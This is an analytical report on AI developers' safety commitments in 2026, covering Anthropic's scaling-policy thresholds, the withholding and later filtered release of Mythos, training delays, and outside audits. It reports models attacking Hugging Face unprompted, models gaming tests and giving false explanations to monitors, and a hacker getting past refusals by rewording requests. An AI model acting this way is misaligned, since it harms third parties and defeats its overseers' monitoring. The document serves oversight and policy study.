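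Anthropic was already having trouble with one of its thresholds. Two weeks before the rewrite, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

### A threshold crossed in November 2026

Anthropic has revised the definition of that threshold twice since, in April and July 2026. There are now two ways to cross it. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the pace it would have without much help from AI. In that case, automation must also plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must be likely.

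Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration in AI progress at less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted version and calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within two per cent, so whoever has the authority to apply a threshold like this one decides whether it has been crossed.

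On 10 November Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. It disclosed this in a filing for its share sale, and Zinner found no separate announcement. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain.

Under the policy, crossing the threshold does not require a pause. The measures in Anthropic's own column are ambitious security research, records of all critical development work in a form AI can search for threats, systematic checks on its models' behaviour, and better in-house testing for jailbreaks. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April and met the Roadmap goal on jailbreaks in October.

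A company bound by the industry's column would have to make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. It would also need similar assurance about its own employees, up to the chief executive. If it could not make the argument, it would have to stop. Anthropic is not bound by that column, so the difference between the columns is a fair measure of what the company gave up in version 3.0.

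### Prudence or retreat

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the change, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He says people who thought the company could not back out of its commitments had misread the earlier versions.

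GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, narrowly sides with Anthropic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. It also likes the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, though both rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments and put nothing in their place.

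GovAI also argues, more sharply, that if the problem is that no company can hold back alone, Anthropic should be pressing for regulation, and that its efforts fell short of what its own reasoning called for. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) quotes this criticism. Amodei partly answered it in November 2026, when he outlined a law with independent auditing and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

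Mowshowitz is much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that people had relied on the old promises when they made important decisions. He notes that Anthropic can now release a model without passing any fixed test, and that it judges its own arguments for safety. He thinks a company that badly wants to proceed can always convince itself that it is safe to do so. He adds that the old policy obliged Anthropic to stay ready for a pause, and that a company that has stopped preparing for one may never seriously consider pausing. The new reports don't reassure him much, since they may come six months apart while new models arrive about every two months.

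He goes too far when he says that nothing in the policy is a commitment, because the promises on ASL-3 protection and regular reports are fairly firm. But those promises concern safeguards and disclosure. He is largely right about when Anthropic would have to stop, and the only clauses that could still force it to stop depend on its rivals.

Mowshowitz also noticed that version 3.0 had no threshold for hacking, although OpenAI and Google both test for it. Less than two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its skill at hacking. The framework therefore did not require the company's best-known act of restraint.

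Defenders can cite that as evidence that flexibility works, along with a more recent case. In late November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. No clause in its policy required the delay. But any company can be more careful than its policy requires, and outsiders need a written promise mainly for when the company would rather go ahead. These examples suggest that Anthropic's leaders take the risks seriously, but don't show what the company would do under different leaders or with less money.

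A promise can also be precise but weak. Along with the delay, Amodei committed Anthropic not to use a new frontier model for research on improving its successors for 14 days after training it. Anyone with access to the company's records could check whether it complied. But Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the shorter period so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. A reader should therefore ask what a clause would require the company to give up, as well as whether anyone could tell if the company broke it.

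### When a rival goes ahead

The frameworks of all three leading developers include provisions about competitors. OpenAI added its provision in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without similar protection, as reported in *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

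Google DeepMind's clause is looser. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company said that its adoption of the protocols as a whole might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The clause could apply even if no rival had released anything dangerous, and Google DeepMind did not commit to announcing when it was relying on the clause.

Anthropic's version 3.4 has an appendix of promises that apply only when its competitors are in a certain position. The company added the appendix after giving up its unconditional promise.

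| Framework | What rivals are doing | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | One has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements, on conditions |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Others have not adopted similar protocols | Google DeepMind may not adopt its own |
| Anthropic, 2026 | None will soon have a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic has one or is about to | Anthropic will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk |
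| Anthropic, 2026 | All that have or will soon have such a model can make strong arguments for safety | Anthropic will match them, and delay if it must |
| Anthropic, 2026 | One has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

A promise to hold back if others do is easier to believe than a promise to hold back alone, as the game in the previous section showed. But Anthropic's appendix does not cover the most likely case, in which several companies have highly capable models and one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, because it is not in the lead and even one careless competitor means that its competitors do not all have strong safety measures.

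Clauses like OpenAI's have another weakness, because the company that wants to relax its safeguards also judges how dangerous its rival is. Two developers could each sincerely decide that the other had relaxed its safeguards first. OpenAI's promise to make a public announcement helps because the rival could then dispute the claim.

### Who can enforce the text

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The officer also interprets the policy, oversees its implementation, proposes changes and receives complaints about breaches, which is a lot to entrust to one employee. Staff can take a complaint to an executive who does not report to the officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member.

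Anthropic's board approves every change to the policy. The board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also both approve any Risk Report in which the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other developers' models are dangerous anyway. This second requirement is one of the better clauses in the policy, because it makes the most tempting excuse for going ahead harder to use.

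The Trust is a body of trustees who may not directly hold Anthropic's stock. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers. However, the board only has to consult the Trust on changes to the policy. The Trust's main power is to elect a majority of the board, but it was slow to do so. It was due to appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Obsolete found that Anthropic's website listed only four directors.

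Anthropic's founders hold most of the remaining power. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the seven co-founders, through a company they own, hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the directors whom the Trust elects. One co-founder, Sam McCandlish, also leads much of the company's safety work, according to his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Ordinary shareholders cannot easily stop the founders from keeping a safety promise. The Trust can object if the founders want to drop one, but its strongest remedy is to replace directors, which is slow when the disputed release is a week away.

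OpenAI's arrangement gives the outside body a more direct role on paper. A Safety Advisory Group of insiders reviews the evidence, and a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, oversees its decisions. But *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says only that these bodies "may" review or oversee the company's judgements on whether a model has enough protection. Both bodies also depend on the staff who do the testing. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes.

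Employees may be the most practical check, since they can see what outsiders cannot. Anthropic promises to show its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, it had promised to show them to all staff with ordinary clearance. It also promises not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

Courts and regulators can enforce only part of what the companies have written. California requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, but Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) says its legal document draws on the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which also covers practices the law does not require. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who complains that Anthropic's legal document has no binding provisions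 on the internal use of models. A reader assessing a promise therefore needs to check which document it is in.

### A checklist for one clause

The strongest remaining promise in Anthropic's policy is the one about being in the lead. Seven questions show how much it constrains the company.

| Question | Anthropic's promise to delay when in the lead |
|---|---|
| When does it apply? | When Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will |
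| Who decides whether it applies? | Anthropic, which admits that it will often lack the information |
| What must the company do? | Delay development and deployment as needed, which could cost it a great deal |
| What ends the duty? | A strong argument that Anthropic has contained the risk, or its belief that it no longer has a significant lead |
| Who judges the argument? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
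| Who can change the clause? | The board, after consulting the Trust, with effect from the day of publication |
| Could an outsider spot a breach? | Rarely, because rivals' unreleased models are secret |

The duty is demanding, and it applies when Anthropic could most easily meet it. But it lasts only while Anthropic believes it is well ahead. With OpenAI close behind, Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, so the clause probably doesn't restrict Anthropic at present.

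## Holding back a model: release, training and internal use

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version, fearing that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers from Brown University had already published their own copy in August, so a similar model was available after six months. Dario Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay on AI companies' warnings. Seven years later his own company had to make a similar decision about a far more capable model.

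### The decision on Mythos

Amodei has said that Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from February 2026. The public learned of the model earlier than the company intended because a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft blog post, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available and would instead give it to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing.

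Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose volunteers maintain software that much of the internet depends on.

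Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic was giving up the mass market but keeping some of its richest customers, so it lost less revenue than it would have under a complete ban on use.

The evidence that Mythos was dangerous was strong but uneven. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in a widely used video program. Sam Altman of OpenAI nevertheless called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helps settle the argument by distinguishing the skill of finding a flaw from that of building an exploit, a working method of attacking through the flaw.

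Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-building, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. It was much less sure that Mythos was a leap in finding flaws. Mythos gave the maintainers of curl, which is among the most heavily checked software in the world, one minor flaw and four false alarms. The large number of flaws the partners found may partly reflect a sudden increase in their spending on searching. Anthropic therefore had a better case for keeping Mythos from attackers than for believing that only Mythos could help defenders.

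### Choosing who gets in

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, but a handful of people in a private online chat group reportedly got into the model on the day it was announced, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's account that the group was still using the model about two weeks later, though not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

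David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, was not surprised. Anthropic had admitted only about 40 companies, but he thought thousands of their employees could probably use the model. He also concluded that China must have it, though that is a guess. His point about numbers applies to any such programme, because each new member makes an unauthorised user more likely.

Even after the programme expanded, it left out nearly everyone who would have to defend a system against a model like Mythos. By June, Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, each of which had to meet security standards first. NATO and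 the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to Techzine.

OpenAI's arrangement is broader. It releases its models to the public with strict guardrails and gives vetted defenders versions with fewer guardrails through its Trusted Access programme. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reports that by May 2026 OpenAI was helping American agencies, state and local governments and allied countries sign up. Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Since October it has offered security professionals three tiers of access, and the original Glasswing members have moved into the Specialized Access tier.

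Vetting the user makes sense for hacking because the request alone often reveals little about the user's intent. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a man who used older models from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he was doing authorised security tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, OpenAI's model flagged one request as a violation and Anthropic's flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. A genuine tester would have asked for much the same things, so a company that cannot identify the user has to refuse both or help both.

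### The wider release

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone. On 9 June it released a Mythos-level model to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the public version came less than three months after the company had judged no existing safeguards sufficient.

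Anthropic called the public version Claude Fable 5. Vetted defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. When a Fable user asks about hacking, biology or chemistry, separate AI systems called classifiers detect the request and pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. They do the same with apparent attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. Anthropic expected the classifiers to redirect requests in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and admitted that they would catch some harmless ones.

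After the release, only a filter kept the public from using the dangerous capability. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that would get past the filter on almost any request, and found none. But Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a short initial test, and Anthropic thought somebody would probably find one eventually. It therefore keeps usage records for 30 days so that it can notice an attack and stop it before many people copy it.

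The release ended after three days, on 12 June, when the American government, worried about a jailbreak, barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone. The company replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique it had seen exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government relented at the end of the month. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test future models before release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers because officials thought the model had similar capabilities.

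These events make Mythos weaker evidence that a company will restrain itself. Anthropic made the April decision on its own, but by the end of that month the White House was reportedly urging it not to give more people access, so it is unclear how much of the later caution was voluntary. The pressure to release came from within Anthropic, and according to Bove, Amodei had resisted a request to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

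### How much time Anthropic gained

Withholding a model protects people only until attackers can get the same capability another way. This can happen when a rival catches up, the model leaks, or someone publishes an equally good open-weight model.

| Event in 2026 | Time since the announcement of 7 April |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised users reportedly get into Mythos | None |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comes close to Mythos on a simulated attack | About a month |
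| Anthropic releases Fable 5 with safeguards | 9 weeks |
| Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completes the simulated attack once in ten runs | 15 weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beats Mythos 5 on the simulated attack | Less than four months |

In April, Anthropic forecast that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skill. Within weeks, AISI found that GPT-5.5 could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 2 of 10 runs. Mythos, the first model to complete the attack, had done so in 3 of 10. With so few runs, a difference of one success could easily be chance. In June, Anthropic shortened its forecast, saying many companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months.

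Those numbers overstate how far GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos. According to Epoch AI, some comparisons used an early version of Mythos, and others used tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score. The version of Mythos that Glasswing members received completed another of AISI's simulated attacks in 3 of 10 runs, while every other model failed all ten. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the trend and Mythos about seven, which would give Anthropic a lead of roughly four months over OpenAI, though both estimates are imprecise. The July result for GPT-5.6 Sol, reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, is consistent with a lead of about that length.

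Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, meaning that at the usual rate of progress, a model as good would have appeared around November. This is different from a seven-month lead over rivals, because a rival can also beat the usual rate, as OpenAI did.

Open-weight models matter most, because their developers cannot vet users, watch for misuse or withdraw a model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared them with closed models. On 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill, recent open-weight models matched closed ones released four to five months earlier. On long simulated attacks, the best open-weight model was nearly seven months behind. Overall, the gap had narrowed since 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper. One long attack run cost about $85 with Anthropic's older models, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19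 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable.

AISI warned that this lag might not predict when open-weight models would match Mythos's leap. Its test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with American government researchers, published in July, showed why. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model completed the simulated network attack once in ten runs, and that its safeguards did not interfere. But when tested on building exploits for 41 real browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target, whereas the leading American models did so on 20. Kimi K3 therefore gave an attacker some of Mythos's dangerous abilities, but not its skill at building exploits, where Mythos was furthest ahead.

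In the most recent measurement, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Barry used Epoch AI's index and AISI used its own tests, so their different figures do not show that the gap has widened again. At a lag of six to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive in October or November 2026.

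The earliest-date rule understates the time Anthropic gained. Taken literally, it gives Anthropic none, because the leak happened on day one. But the intruders could use the model without having a copy of it, they reportedly attacked nobody, and Anthropic could still shut them out. OpenAI's progress did not immediately give attackers the full capability either, because OpenAI also restricted its least guarded versions. For an attacker who wanted the whole capability with no guardrails, the delay was at least three and a half months and probably six or seven. A company planning to withhold a similar model could reasonably assume about half a year, and should be ready for much less if someone steals the weights.

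### Whether the time was worth having

Uren argues that open-weight models make the debate over Mythos pointless. Ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model, he writes, and the man who broke into 14 companies could now do the same with a free model on his own computer. He calls keeping models like Mythos from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and thinks governments should prepare for everyone to have one on their own computer and focus on securing computer systems.

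He is right about ordinary hacking, but Mythos was dangerous because it could do things that ordinary hackers and the free models of the time could not. The Kimi K3 results, published a month after his article, show that much of this gap remained. His own recommendation also takes time to carry out. If every organisation has to secure its systems before these capabilities spread, a six-month delay is useful, even though it will end.

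How useful it is to hold back a model depends on how many software flaws people repair in the meantime. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla alone had found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

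Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. Mythos had marked 6,202 flaws in it as serious. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75, or about one in seven. The Cloud Security Alliance gives 97 repairs out of 1,596 reports for flaws of every severity. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

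In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier is suspicious of these figures, objecting that almost nothing had been repaired and that Anthropic would not release the details. Timing partly explains this. People who discover a flaw conventionally keep it secret for 90 days so that the maintainer can fix it, and most of the reports were more recent than that. Anthropic also had a fair reason for not disclosing flaws that attackers could still use. But it admitted that the low number of repairs also reflected a real problem.

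Anthropic released Fable 5 on the 63rd day after announcing Mythos. Even a maintainer who had received a report on the first day would still have had 27 of the usual 90 days left to fix the flaw. Users then have to install the fix, which can take much longer. Anthropic was therefore relying on Fable's safeguards, including its filter, to protect systems that defenders had not finished fixing.

Giving defenders the strongest model may also matter less than giving them staff and money. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws, mainly because they were working on their own code and did not have to wait for a volunteer. While a model is withheld, it would probably be most useful to pay people to check reports and write fixes, but the $4 million in donations was far less than the $100 million in credits for finding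 more flaws.

A similar delay might achieve less in biology. Serious software flaws that Mythos found took two weeks on average to repair, but a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. Anthropic has been correspondingly stricter about biology. At launch, Fable passed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model, and the company planned to give only a small number of researchers access to a version without that restriction.

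### Why an unreleased model is not a contained one

During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased, attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face fended off the attack only with real effort and the help of open-weight models.

Withholding a model protects people from its would-be users. It did not protect Hugging Face, because the danger came from the model's own conduct while its developer was using it. The developer's security during internal work matters as much as its decision about release, and a company may be tempted to take less care with a model it believes is confined to its own systems.

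An unreleased model can also be stolen. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, a number that Amodei considered typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. Before the fixes, Anthropic had been keeping some of the world's most dangerous models while its systems had these flaws. It has since set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

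Late in November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. The report, summarised by Daily Sabah, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. The two main worries were that rewarding a model in training for passing tests can teach it to cheat and get around its restrictions, and that advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning. Some models have given false explanations that seemed designed to satisfy the people monitoring them.

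Staff were debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use, and whether to continue training new ones. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. Some also feared that executives would put profit before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back releases even if doing so hurt its own interests.

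Anthropic has a commercial reason to say this, because it sells access to its models, but the Hugging Face attack supports the claim. If a model deceives its monitors, keeping it internal leaves it with the people who can give it the most valuable access, including to the code and computers that will produce its successor. Fewer outsiders can discover what is wrong with it, and rivals know less about it, which makes them more likely to assume the worst and speed up.

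Internal use still has advantages over public release. Criminals cannot rent the model, and the company can stop every copy at once if it is monitoring them. It can also share some results without sharing the model. A mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with the help of an unreleased Claude model, and other people can check the proof without access to the model. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that one option under consideration is to offer advanced models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. This would suit theorems better than software, because customers would have to run the software to benefit from it.

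### Delaying the next model

A company that delays training a model avoids the dangers of both internal use and release for as long as the delay lasts, because a model that does not exist cannot attack anyone or be stolen.

Anthropic has delayed training a model at least once. In late November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, which moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic wanted more time to protect its weights and improve the model's alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders.

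The delay applies to a future model, and Anthropic kept selling its current ones. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing for the share sale, so investors heard of it before the public did. Outsiders cannot confirm either the original date or the new one.

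Six weeks is still a substantial sacrifice if Amodei is right that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months, so the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. A company would lose much more of its market position if a rival released a better model during those weeks. Amodei has said that holding Mythos back from February to June probably used up a large part of Anthropic's lead of several months.

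The public benefit depends on what the extra staff achieve. If they make the weights harder to steal, this will protect every later model too. Anthropic alone decides when the new safeguards are good enough, and if they are not ready in January, it can extend the delay or start anyway.

### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

Under its other new restriction, Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving the model's successors. During the wait, it may still use the model for security, alignment and safety work once it has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei calls the rule an experiment that the company could extend, and he wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait longer.

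The rule addresses a feedback loop in which each model helps to build a better one. METR staff who worked inside Anthropic from August to October estimated that models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80 per cent of the speed-up. According to Anthropic's index of its research work, which Tech Trenches also cites, Claude leads 26 per cent of that work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. A model with a hidden fault could therefore pass the fault to its successor, or hide it better there, before anyone had properly examined the first model.

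A 14-day wait will hardly slow the loop, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research a tenth faster than its predecessor did, the company loses little more than one day's progress by waiting 14 days, and about eight days' progress by waiting 90. It would lose more if the jump in capability were much larger, but the rule mainly provides time for testing.

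Two weeks is a short time for testing. The Glasswing partners had been using Mythos for several weeks when Anthropic announced it, and they were still learning what it could do. If new models arrive about every two months, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would keep each one out of capability research until its successor was almost ready or finished. That would nearly break the loop in which each model helps build the next, a far larger sacrifice than the one Anthropic has chosen to make alone.

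The exemption could weaken the rule further. Research on getting a model to follow instructions reliably may make it both safer and more useful to customers, and Anthropic decides whether that work counts as safety research. A strict reading would stop some valuable safety research for two weeks, while a generous one would let much of the ordinary work continue as safety research.

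## Checking that the restraint is real

Anthropic's 14-day rule and the delay to its next model both concern work that outsiders cannot normally see. Outsiders can learn about it from the company's own reports, tests of a finished model, an audit of the company's records, or evaluators working inside the company. These sources are listed roughly in order of how much they can detect, from least to most.

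### Reports, tests and audits

A company's report on itself contains only what the company looked for and chose to disclose. Anthropic discloses a good deal. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes three measures the company has published. In one, Anthropic reports that its monitors blocked about one in every 47,000 decisions made by more than 30,000 AI agents working on research and engineering. In another, it reports that safety work used 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research in one week of July. These figures do not show how many bad decisions the monitors missed, whether the week was typical, or what Anthropic counted as safety work.

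In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits he was wrong to be sceptical of the company's risk reports, because the August report included a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. He finds the report reassuring only if he assumes that the company did not silently leave out the worst. He also doubts that a law could specify such a report tightly enough to stop a less willing company from gaming it.

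An outsider who tests a finished model can catch a company that understates what the model can do, but only within the limits of the test. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not tell how much more it could do.

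Even a perfect test would not show when training began, what staff did with the model beforehand, or whether the company has a stronger one. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI. This access provides some of what a test would miss, but METR still depended on each company to identify its most capable model, and the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

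An auditor of process compares a company's claims with its records and with what its staff say. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its size, its wording and the difficulty people have in estimating how much AI helps them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of the reviewers' questions, but much of the evidence behind the report was not public. For a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR read the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, which gave readers an outside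 opinion on cuts they could not inspect.

Auditors can work only with the records they get. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned a two-day investigation at OpenAI that ended up taking six days over three visits. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the investigators got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the investigators changed its emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings, but said that their judgement calls had been affected by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. That pressure is harder for a reader to spot than a redaction.

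Evaluators who depend on companies for access have a reason to be polite to them even when nobody pays for the evaluation. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies for its work, although it acknowledges that they have provided access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. California's frontier-model bill could have changed this, but legislators removed third-party audits from it shortly before it passed. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* concluded that catching a company in breach would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up.

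| Method | What it can detect | Who pays | Who sees the data | Who may publish | What a company could still conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company report | Problems the company looked for | The company | Its own staff | The company | Anything it leaves out |
| Outside test of a finished model | Capabilities and weak safeguards | Donors, in METR's case, with tokens from companies | The tester, who may see only the model's answers | The tester, though a contract may require consent for confidential facts | Stronger models, training dates and internal use |
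| Audit of process | Claims that do not match the records | The same as for tests, in METR's case | The auditor, for records the company supplies | The auditor, after the company's redactions | Missing records and anything that happens after the audit |
| Embedded evaluator | Decisions and breaches as they happen | The same as for tests, in METR's case | The evaluator, outside closed areas | At Anthropic's top level, the evaluator, after limited redactions | Work in closed areas, unrecorded conversations and whatever a small team has no time to read |

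### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff investigated how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Their review went much deeper than an ordinary audit, but it had a fixed subject and an end date. According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz reproduces, the evidence available to them included the test scores of unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of training methods, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

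METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The range around that estimate, 1.3 to 3, reflects the reviewers' judgement of all the evidence. A narrower calculation used Anthropic's version of a capability index, a single score that combines many tests. It showed that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

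METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models). It tentatively attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI. Staff interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, but METR warned that such reports are hard to interpret. It had given a similar warning when Anthropic relied on a survey in February.

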